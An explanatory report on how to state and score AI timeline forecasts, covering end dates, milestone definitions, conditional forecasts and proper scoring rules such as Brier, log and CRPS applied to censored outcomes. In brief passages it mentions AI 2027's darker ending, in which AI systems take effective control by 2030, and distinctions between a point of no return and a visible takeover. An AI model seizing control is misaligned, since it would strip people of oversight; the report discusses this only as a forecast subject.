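# Scoring long-range AI timeline forecasts, and how end dates decide what counts as correct

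## What a timeline forecast claims and what is needed to check it

An AI timeline forecast is a statement of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or doing every job that people now do at a computer. Company heads, academic researchers, forecasting groups and survey respondents make these forecasts, for dates from a few months to several decades ahead. Many concern transformative AI, which means AI whose effects on the world would be comparable to or larger than those of the industrial revolution.

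Some forecast dates have recently moved much closer. On 5 November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who had placed the worst dangers perhaps a decade away now place them within the next few years, though others still dispute many of their premises. Events will eventually settle part of that dispute, but only for forecasts stated precisely enough to check. Most of the usual ways of stating a timeline leave out something needed to check it.

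### A probability for every date

The most complete timeline forecast spreads 100% of the probability over all the dates when a milestone might arrive, including "never" if the forecaster thinks that possible. Here is an invented example from a forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
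| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| 2051–2100 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The mean, which averages all the dates weighted by their probabilities, is about 2036. These summaries of the same forecast differ because the distribution has a long late tail. The milestone cannot arrive before 2027, but it could arrive very late. The mean is especially sensitive to that tail. If the forecaster moved her last 10% a century later, the mean would move to 2046, but the mode and median would not change. If she put even 1% on "never", the mean date would be undefined. For this reason, forecasters mostly quote modes and medians.

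The mode is the easiest to misunderstand. Our forecaster calls 2028 the most likely year, but she also thinks there is a 70% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of 2028, so a critic who declares her wrong on 1 January 2029 has misread her forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The year in the title was close to its authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay from 2027 to the 2030s. The same article quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and had since become "a bit longer still". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since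 AI 2027*, the group objected that newspapers had compared old modes with new medians and had mistaken results computed with a colleague's settings for Kokotajlo's own view. It also admitted that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently.

### Event, end date, conditions and ruling

Before the outcome is known, a forecaster who wants a forecast to be checkable has to specify the event, the end date, any conditions, and the rule for judging whether the forecast was correct.

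The event a forecast predicts can be hard to define precisely. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but "powerful AI" could mean many things. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore sets out a more exact version of the prediction, which events could prove true or false, and gives that version a probability of about 6%. The same forecaster would have given a looser reading of "powerful AI" a higher probability.

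The end date is the date when a question closes, a checker looks at a forecast or a scenario stops. The same forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on which end date is used. Suppose that the milestone in the table arrives in 2032, and that a forecaster gave it a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2035. At the end of 2028 she is on the right side of 50%, because she thought the milestone would probably not have arrived and it hasn't. At the end of 2030 she is on the wrong side, because she thought it probably would have arrived and it still hasn't. At the end of 2035 she is on the right side again, because she thought it probably would have arrived and it has.

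The forecast range is the time between making a forecast and its end date. A checker needs to know both the date of the forecast and the predicted year, because forecasters revise their predictions. For example, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If coding is fully automated in 2028, the two forecasts should receive different scores.

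Forecast range is easy to confuse with METR's "time horizon", which is a length of task. METR collects tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and works out the task length at which an AI model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of 14 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours. The figure describes current ability and contains no date. Forecasters use it as evidence by extending its growth to the level they think a milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would. How far the measure applies to ordinary work is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it reflects benchmark tasks with clear-cut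 answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to far shorter tasks in practice.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to take over AI research at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urge the industry to pause. If companies did so, the forecast would no longer apply and would be neither right nor wrong, though the forecasters would still have to say how long a pause must last to count as substantial. Some studies set out to collect conditional forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting, to estimate the chance that AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human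 researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If AI doesn't match them by then, nobody will be able to score those answers.

The last requirement is a ruling, or resolution, which decides whether the event happened under criteria written in advance. In the blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic of short timelines set a firm end date, the close of 2027, and listed what he expected by then. One item was that "nothing particularly scary happens", and two honest readers could disagree about whether that came true. Another item, that AI will not have fully automated AI research, is much better, but someone still has to say what "fully" covers and whose evidence counts. The evidence may not even be public. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing their November estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most important data behind it, as Mother Jones reported. Anyone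 ruling on how fast progress is inside the company would have to decide how far to trust a report whose most important data they cannot see.

### A distribution, a year, a survey median and a scenario

A timeline forecast can be checked at any end date if it gives a full probability distribution over dates, names the event, and includes a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. People more often see timelines that give less information.

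A forecast that names a single year, such as "AGI by 2030", might give the forecaster's mode, their median, or the date by which they feel almost certain AGI will arrive. Without a probability, readers can't tell how surprised the forecaster would be if that year passed without AGI. If the forecast is read as a claim that AGI will arrive in exactly that year, it will usually be wrong even if the forecaster's beliefs are sensible. For example, the forecaster in the table gives her most likely year only a 20% probability.

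A survey median is the middle answer from a group. If three respondents give 2029, 2035 and 2070 as their own medians, the survey median is 2035, and it would still be 2035 if the last of them had answered 2200. It doesn't show how far apart the respondents' answers are or how unsure each respondent is. When the milestone arrives, some respondents may look good and others bad, so judging the survey by its median means judging a summary that perhaps none of them believed.

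A scenario describes one possible future and may or may not be meant as a forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the large points, such as timing and government involvement, and filled in many details that they considered individually unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the story's AI systems acquire. Adding details makes the whole scenario less likely to be correct, even when each detail is probable. Ten independent claims with an 80% chance each have only about an 11% chance of all being true.

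A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step can also be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. If the writer always chooses the more likely duration, the story finishes in five years. But the chance that all five steps go fast is about 8%, and the most likely total is eleven years, with two slow steps. A commenter raised this point about skewed distributions in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, and one of the scenario's authors replied that by "mode" they had meant only the most likely year for the AI milestone. Lifland described a related problem in the AXRP interview. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, "nothing drastic" is the best guess for every month, but a two-year story built from those guesses will more likely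 than not miss at least one such event.

It makes little sense to score a scenario sentence by sentence, as though its authors had bet on each one. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, faster than most of the futures the team expected. A checker can fairly judge a scenario on the order and pace of its main developments, provided its authors said how likely they thought that pace was.

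### Which milestone

When the host of AXRP asked Lifland why superhuman AI might come in 2027, Lifland first asked what he meant by superhuman AI, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about". The milestones form a rough sequence.

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) extends the idea to all AI research, in that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Both definitions depend on a hypothetical choice that no company is likely to face in public, so a judge would need substitute evidence. The second milestone may come well after the first because research takes more than programming, in particular research taste, a sense of which experiments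 are worth running.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, but definitions differ on which tasks count and how well the AI must do them. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter related term, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Superintelligence is more capable still. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

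How quickly one of these milestones follows another depends on a feedback loop in which AI that automates research can help build better AI, which does research even faster. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Lifland told AXRP that AGI could plausibly follow coding automation within months or a year, though he stressed that the strength of this loop is very uncertain. The group's November forecasts reflect the same uncertainty, since Lifland and colleagues all thought an SAR likely to arrive in 2027 but gave estimates from 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028.

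Economic transformation is a different kind of milestone because it happens outside the laboratory. Firms have to adopt the technology, and somebody has to build the power plants, factories and robots. Even *AI 2027*, which assumes a strong feedback loop, puts the explosion in AI capability in 2027 and the industrial explosion in 2028. In the darker of its two endings, AI systems have effective control of everything by 2030.

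Loss of human control is the vaguest item on the list. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, separates the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the visible takeover and from the death of everyone. Years could pass between these events, and the point of no return might go unnoticed at the time. When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something milder, like a gradual loss of influence. So two people who name 2027 and 2040 may not disagree, if one means research automation and the other means a transformed economy.

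### One event, seen once

Even when a forecast has a clear event, an end date, no unmet conditions and an agreed ruling, the verdict is little evidence of how good the forecaster is. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets an answer the next day, and after a few hundred such days anyone can count whether it rained on about 70% of them. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its arrival can't be checked this way.

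If one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, another gives it 40%, and it arrives in 2029, the first did better. But both considered the event fairly likely, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by only three to two. Luck is more misleading when there are many forecasters to choose from. If twenty people each name a different year from 2027 to 2046, and the milestone arrives in that period, one of them will be exactly right whatever method they used, and the public will hear about that person.

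Checking several milestones from the same forecaster provides less evidence than checking the same number of independent ones, because the outcomes are correlated. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that he considers the time until coding automation and the time from there to superintelligence closely correlated, since both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing power and research effort produces. A forecaster may get five dates all right or all wrong depending on whether they are right about that one quantity.

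A single observation can be strong evidence against a forecast that gave it a very low probability. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that the speed-up had reached about 1.7 times. If a rival model had given that outcome a 40% chance, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one, and the group concluded that its own model was wrong somewhere. The strength of this evidence depends on the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall pace of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a pace near the low end of that range would conflict much less with the August model.

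## How scoring rules treat an event that has not happened yet

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic had already happened, so it could count against a model that had given it a low probability. Most milestones in timeline forecasts haven't happened yet, so someone checking today learns only that they will happen later, if at all. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, because they know only that those patients will die sometime after the study's last day. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has methods for scoring forecasts against these observations, and its literature documents several scoring mistakes.

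### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. One obvious rule is to score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, shows that forecasters can do better under this rule by reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Her score averages 0.72 over many rolls if she says 17%, but 0.80 if she says 5%.

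Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating anything other than her true probabilities, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed the idea into a principled way of assessing forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

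For yes-or-no questions, the best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Both appear here as penalties, so lower is better, though Metaculus and some authors reverse the sign. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

The penalty is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The rule is proper because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q.

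The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. As Metaculus points out, going from 99% to 99.9% lowers a forecaster's penalty by only 0.009 if she is right, but raises it from 4.6 to 6.9 if she is wrong. If she says 100% and is wrong, her penalty is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

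The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a reader should shift trust from one forecaster to the other. If one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did, their log scores differ by the logarithm of two, whatever the two probabilities were.

### Two forecasters and two end dates

Ana and Ben are forecasting the same AI milestone. Each thinks the risk of its arrival stays constant from year to year, but Ana's median is 3 years from now and Ben's is 20. If a year begins without the milestone, Ana gives it about a 21% chance of arriving that year, and Ben gives it about 3.4%. The probability that it hasn't arrived after t years, called the survival probability S(t), is 2^(−t/3) for Ana and 2^(−t/20) for Ben. The probability that it has arrived is F(t) = 1 − S(t).

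| Arrives within | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 37.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 years | 68.5% | 15.9% |
| 10 years | 90.1% | 29.3% |
| 20 years | 99.0% | 50.0% |

If the milestone arrives exactly four years from now, the answer to "Will it arrive within 2 years?" is no. Ana's Brier score is 0.370², or 0.137, and Ben's is 0.067², or 0.0045, so Ben wins easily. The answer to "Will it arrive within 5 years?" is yes, and Ana wins easily, with a score of 0.099 to Ben's 0.707. The log score gives the same winners, with penalties of 0.46 for Ana and 0.07 for Ben on the two-year question, and 0.38 for Ana and 1.84 for Ben on the five-year question.

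The choice of end date determined which forecaster scored better. For the same reason, comparing scores from different sets of questions is of little use. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores for competing forecasts are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. Ben's 0.0045 on the two-year question would look far better than a rival's 0.2 on a ten-year question, but the comparison would not show which of them was the better forecaster.

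One common remedy is a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery show that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. For the skill score based on the Brier score, the advantage from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but this helps little with a milestone that happens only once.

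### The Brier score at every end date

If the result depends on the end date, one solution is to use all of them. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score for "Will it have arrived by time t?" and adds it up over every possible t:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − x(t))² dt

Here x(t) is 0 for dates before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the score as the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds.

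If the milestone arrives after four years, Ana's penalty is 0.60 for the end dates before it arrives, when she was too confident, and 0.34 for those afterwards. Her total is 0.94. Ben's penalty is only 0.02 for the end dates before the arrival but 10.93 for those afterwards, because he gave a sizeable chance that the milestone would still not have arrived after 10, 20 or 30 years. His total is 10.96.

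The CRPS is measured in years. If a forecaster puts all her probability on one date, her score is the number of years by which she missed. If the milestone arrives in 2032, someone certain of 2031 gets a penalty of 1, and someone certain of 2060 gets 28. The log score would give both an infinite penalty, because it depends only on the probability at the date of arrival and gives no credit for a near miss.

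Almost all of Ben's penalty comes from end dates that are still in the future when the milestone arrives. A checker can calculate it anyway, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2050 and every other later date. But a year without an arrival settles the answer only for dates up to the present. This asymmetry causes most of the difficulty in scoring timelines.

### The evidence in years without an arrival

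If the milestone has not arrived yet, a checker can't say how far off either forecaster's median is, but each forecaster gave a definite probability that it would not have arrived by now.

After two years, that probability was 0.933 for Ben and 0.630 for Ana, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in Ben's favour. It is about 2.7 after five years and 7.1 after ten. A reader who began by trusting them equally should put about 60% on Ben's model after two years, 73% after five and 88% after ten. The ratio grows slowly, by about 22% a year, so the reader lacks strong grounds to drop Ana's model until about ten years have passed, more than three times her median. Even then, her model gave a 10% chance that the event would take that long.

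How quickly the evidence builds depends on the whole distribution. A third forecaster might share Ana's median of three years but put all her probability between the second year and the fourth. Five years without the milestone would completely rule out her forecast, but would put Ana only 2.7 to 1 behind Ben. A checker who knew only the medians could not distinguish the third forecast from Ana's.

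The milestone's arrival is much stronger evidence than a year without it. In the four-year case, the likelihood ratio just before the arrival is about 2.2 in Ben's favour. The arrival then favours Ana by a factor of 20/3, or about 6.7, because that is the ratio of her arrival rate to Ben's. Together, the wait and the arrival favour Ana by about 3 to 1. If the milestone arrived after about 9.7 years, the evidence from the wait and the arrival would cancel out, and any later arrival would favour Ben. An arrival at year 12, for example, would be evidence for Ben over Ana, even though his median is 20 years.

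### Two scores for a fixed checking date

A score for an unfinished forecast has to work whether or not the milestone has arrived by the checking date, c, which must be fixed in advance. Two such scores follow from the rules above.

The censored log score uses the probability density at the moment of arrival, written f(t), which is the probability per year around that moment. If nothing has happened, it uses the survival probability instead:

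Penalty = −ln f(t) if the milestone arrived at time t, no later than c

Penalty = −ln S(c) if it had not arrived by c

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this score is proper. The proof splits the difference between the expected scores of the true distribution and any other forecast into two parts. One part measures the error in the forecast's probability that the event happens by c, and the other measures the error in its timing, given that the event happens by c. Both parts are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. These are never negative, so no false forecast can have a better expected score than the true one.

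The other score is CRPS with the integral stopped at c:

Penalty = ∫ (F(t) − x(t))² dt, from t = 0 to t = c

The sum of the Brier scores for each date up to the checking date is a proper scoring rule. By the checking date, it is known whether the milestone had arrived by each earlier date, so every score in the sum can be calculated. Forecasters minimize each expected score, and therefore the expected total, by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

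Lerch and colleagues give general versions of both scores, which use a weight to emphasize the range of outcomes that matters most. They were interested in extreme events, but their formulas reduce to the two above when the weight is 1 for every date up to c and 0 afterwards.

The table gives both scores for Ana and Ben at several checking dates.

| Checked after | What has happened | Censored log score (Ana / Ben) | CRPS up to the check (Ana / Ben) |
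|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Nothing yet | 0.46 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.003 |
| 5 years | Nothing yet | 1.16 / 0.17 | 1.02 / 0.04 |
| 10 years | Nothing yet | 2.31 / 0.35 | 4.35 / 0.31 |
| 4.5 years | Arrived at 4 years | 2.39 / 3.50 | 0.67 / 0.40 |
| 5 years | Arrived at 4 years | 2.39 / 3.50 | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| 10 years | Arrived at 4 years | 2.39 / 3.50 | 0.92 / 3.74 |

Six months after the milestone arrives, the two scores rank Ana and Ben differently. Ana has the better log score as soon as the milestone arrives, and the log scores don't change after that. Ben still has the better CRPS at six months, because it counts the four years in which he was rightly doubtful and only half a year in which he was wrong. Ana takes the lead on CRPS shortly before the five-year mark, and her lead then grows with every year that the checker includes. Both rules are proper, which means that honest forecasts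 score best on average, but they can still rank two forecasters differently on a single outcome.

The log score is better for deciding which forecaster to believe. Lerch and colleagues invoke the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if one of two candidate distributions is true, no test tells them apart better than one based on their likelihood ratio. In favor of CRPS, *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) argues that the log score is too sensitive, punishing confident errors so harshly that it leads to overly cautious forecasts with very wide ranges. The paper trained models to predict when patients would die, and reports sharper predictions with a score based on CRPS. But it used records of millions of patients. With a single milestone, a checker who prefers CRPS should at least commit to the checking date before anyone knows the outcome.

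Neither score depends on what a forecaster believes about the time after c. If Ben kept his probabilities for the first ten years but moved all his later probability to "never", his scores at year 10 would be the same. On the day of the forecast, both scores are zero for everybody, so comparing forecasters that early requires other methods.

### Disagreements about which scores are proper

Avati and colleagues proposed a slightly different formula, Survival-CRPS. If the event hasn't happened by the end of the observation period, the penalty is the integral of F(t)² up to that point, as above. If it has happened, the penalty is the full CRPS, which runs over all future dates. Rindt and colleagues showed that this rule isn't proper, although Avati and colleagues had said it was.

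Survival-CRPS mistakenly counts all the later end dates when the event arrives early, but not when it fails to arrive. A forecaster is therefore penalized for long timelines in the first case and never rewarded for them in the second. Suppose that Ben's beliefs are exactly right and the check comes after five years. If he reports them honestly, his expected penalty is about 1.99. If he keeps his probabilities for the first five years but claims that the milestone is otherwise certain to arrive immediately afterwards, his stated median shortens from 20 years to 5 and his expected penalty falls to about 0.37.

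Rindt and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with random observation periods, where the average time to the event was on the order of 100 units and the average observation period was 10. A false forecast with an average of 25 got a better Survival-CRPS (1.65) than the true distribution (3.88). The censored log score ranked the true distribution higher.

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, accepts that Survival-CRPS is improper but notes that the proof for the censored log score assumes a forecast with a smooth probability for every instant. People and computer models usually divide time into intervals, and a checking date may fall inside one. For instance, the invented forecaster in the first table of this report gave a 55% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2030 and a further 20% to 2031–2035. If a checker looks at the end of 2032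 and the event has not happened, her survival probability could be anything from 25% to 45%, depending on how she would have spread the 20% over those five years.

Yanagisawa proves that a binned log score is proper if it uses the correct weight, which is the probability that the event will happen in the rest of the current interval, given that it hasn't happened yet. Calculating this weight requires the true distribution, which nobody has. His simpler version sets the weight to zero, which is nearly right when the intervals are short, and his experiments suggest using more than 16 of them. *Survival Models* (2024) states that the simpler version is also proper if the true cumulative probability rises in a straight line within each interval. For a timeline forecast, an easier solution is to check it on the last day of an interval. No part of the interval then remains, so the correct weight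 is exactly zero.

Yanagisawa also concludes that the simplified log score is the only one of his extended rules usable for evaluating forecasts, since those based on the Brier score and on a version of CRPS with intervals also need unknown weights. This conclusion need not apply to CRPS stopped at the checking date, because his setting is different. Patients leave medical studies at different times, and for a patient who died, the records may not show when observation would otherwise have ended. A forecast checker can set one calendar date for everyone and ignore all later end dates. Rindt and colleagues derive this version of CRPS in their appendix by assuming that the censoring date is known.

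The same difference makes another medical technique unnecessary. According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), the standard way to adapt the Brier score to censored data is to weight each observation by the inverse of its probability of remaining uncensored, so that patients who stay in a study also stand in for those who left. Rindt and colleagues show that the resulting score can favour false forecasts if these probabilities are estimated wrongly, but no estimates are needed when everyone has the same checking date.

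All these proofs require the time of checking to be independent of the time of the event. This holds when forecasts are checked on a fixed calendar date, but not when a magazine decides to grade AI forecasters in the week after a breakthrough.

### Scoring only the events that happened

People tend to evaluate forecasts after something dramatic happens. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people without a warning from them. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists gave great attention to economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight. Lerch and colleagues use both examples to illustrate what they call the forecaster's dilemma, which is that if people evaluate forecasts only after catastrophes,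 forecasters do best by always predicting one.

Lerch and colleagues used a simulation with 10,000 random outcomes to show that scoring only the largest outcomes can favour a worse forecaster. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance about each outcome. An "extremist" had the same information but always shifted the forecast far upwards. Over all outcomes, the average CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.96 and the extremist 0.79. The ranking also reversed under the log score. When Lerch and colleagues instead applied proper scores weighted towards large outcomes, without discarding any cases, the perfect forecaster again scored better.

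A general result from earlier work shows how far the distortion can go. If any proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is the true distribution multiplied by the same weight and rescaled to add up to 100%. Scoring only some outcomes is the same as giving the others a weight of zero.

If Ana and Ben are scored only when the milestone arrives within five years, each gets the best expected score by taking their real probabilities for those five years and rescaling them to total 100%. Ben's reported median would fall from 20 years to about 2.4, and Ana's from 3 years to about 1.8. They would publish nearly the same forecast despite their large disagreement, and both would say that the milestone was certain to arrive within five years.

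*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the incentive with a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. People check whether the forecast was good only on such days. A forecaster who knows this can exaggerate the chance of extreme demand, because the forecast will look good whenever anyone checks.

The opposite selection is just as misleading. If a critic scores AI predictions only when their date has passed without the predicted event, forecasters get the best score by predicting that the event will never happen.

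### Questions that can close early only as "yes"

The same bias can arise without anybody choosing cases. A question such as "Will AI do X by the end of 2036?" can close as "yes" on the day AI does X, but it can't close as "no" until the end of 2036. A track record that counts each question as soon as it closes will therefore fill up with "yes" answers first.

Suppose a forecasting site opens 100 questions about unrelated milestones, each with a ten-year limit. Every milestone has a constant yearly risk and a true 50% chance of arriving in time. After three years, about 19 questions will have closed, all as "yes". A forecaster who correctly said 50% each time has an average Brier score of 0.25 and seems much too cautious. Another who said 95% each time has an average of 0.0025 and looks much more accurate. After ten years, about half the questions will have closed as "no". The first forecaster's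 average is still 0.25, but the second's has risen to about 0.45.

For most of the decade, the record is misleading and makes people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are. For questions that can close early only as "no", such as whether a record will stand until 2036, the bias is toward "no" instead. A fair running tally would leave out every question until its scheduled end date had passed, even if the answer was already known. It would also be fair to score everyone on the probability they gave that each milestone would arrive by today, but this needs a forecast for every date.

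A related problem affects forecasters who update a prediction while a question is open. Metaculus averages each person's score over the life of the question, weighting each prediction by how long it stood. Its guide gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the average covered only the time until the question closed, a forecaster could score well by predicting nearly 100% at the start, when the question can close only as "yes", and lowering the prediction towards the end, when "no" becomes possible.

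Suppose a question runs for two years. The event has a 20% chance of happening on the last day of the first year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of happening on the last day of the second. The honest forecast during the first year is 36%. That forecast determines the whole average score if the event happens in the first year, but only half of it otherwise, so it counts twice as much when the event happens early. Under the log score, the forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting about 47% in the first year instead of 36%.

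Metaculus corrects for this by averaging scores until the scheduled closing date and counting the time after an early "yes" as zero. On its main scale, zero is the score for treating all outcomes as equally likely. The first year's prediction then makes up half the average whatever happens, and 36% is again the best answer. However, a forecaster who was confident and right can get a small score if the event came early, a result covered in the Metaculus guide.

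### Outcomes beyond the last date on offer

Metaculus also asks people to spread their probability over a range of dates with an upper bound. If the event happens within the range, their score depends on the density they gave to that date. The site adds a small uniform amount to everyone's density so that a complete miss doesn't get an infinite penalty. If the event hasn't happened by the upper bound, the site scores the probability they put after that bound, as though the question had been "Will the date be later than the upper bound?"

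Apart from that small adjustment and the site's rescaling, this is the censored log score with the upper bound as the checking date. On a question with a ten-year range, Ana would assign a probability of 9.9% to dates beyond the bound, and Ben would assign 70.7%. If the milestone had not happened after ten years, their penalties would be 2.31 and 0.35, the same as in the table above.

Metaculus doesn't collect the shape of the forecast outside the question's range. If the range is ten years, someone who expects the milestone in year 11 and someone who thinks it is impossible get the same score if they leave the same probability beyond the bound. The position of the bound therefore decides which disagreements the question can settle. Forecasters must still state how likely the event is to fall outside the range. A forecast conditional on arrival before 2100 leaves that probability out, so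 nobody can work out how likely the forecaster thought it was that a given run of years would pass without the event.

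## How dates, definitions and conditions in a question change the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting studies with AI experts and superforecasters, asks for the probability that AGI arrives before 2100. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put it at 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median expert thought it as likely as not to arrive by 2050. Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

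If one person gave both numbers, she would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, which is half of 80%. Her unconditional median would be the year in which her conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The two published numbers don't show which year that is. If she spread the other 40% evenly from 2050 to 2100, it would be about 2062. If she gave AGI only a 45% chance of arriving before 2100, her unconditional median would be after 2100, even though her conditional median could still be 2050.

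FRI's numbers are medians across many people, though, and multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. The two invented panels below each have three people and the same two medians as FRI's experts.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2100 (both panels) | 60% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Panel A: by 2050, if before 2100 | 80% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
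| Panel A: by 2050 overall | 48% | 24% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Panel B: by 2050, if before 2100 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Panel B: by 2050 overall | 30% | 24% | 76% | 30% |

So 40% is a reasonable guess for FRI's experts, but only someone with the individual answers could calculate the real figure. It can't be above 50%, because at least half of the experts gave a conditional median of 2050 or later.

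FRI's question uses a demanding definition of AGI, which is AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. The 80% is the chance that most panelists will agree that such AI exists. Forecasts about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. According to a commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI presented an earlier result from the same panel as an ordinary probability and later corrected it. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say, by 2030, that the state of AI most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will.

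### One event, two ways of asking

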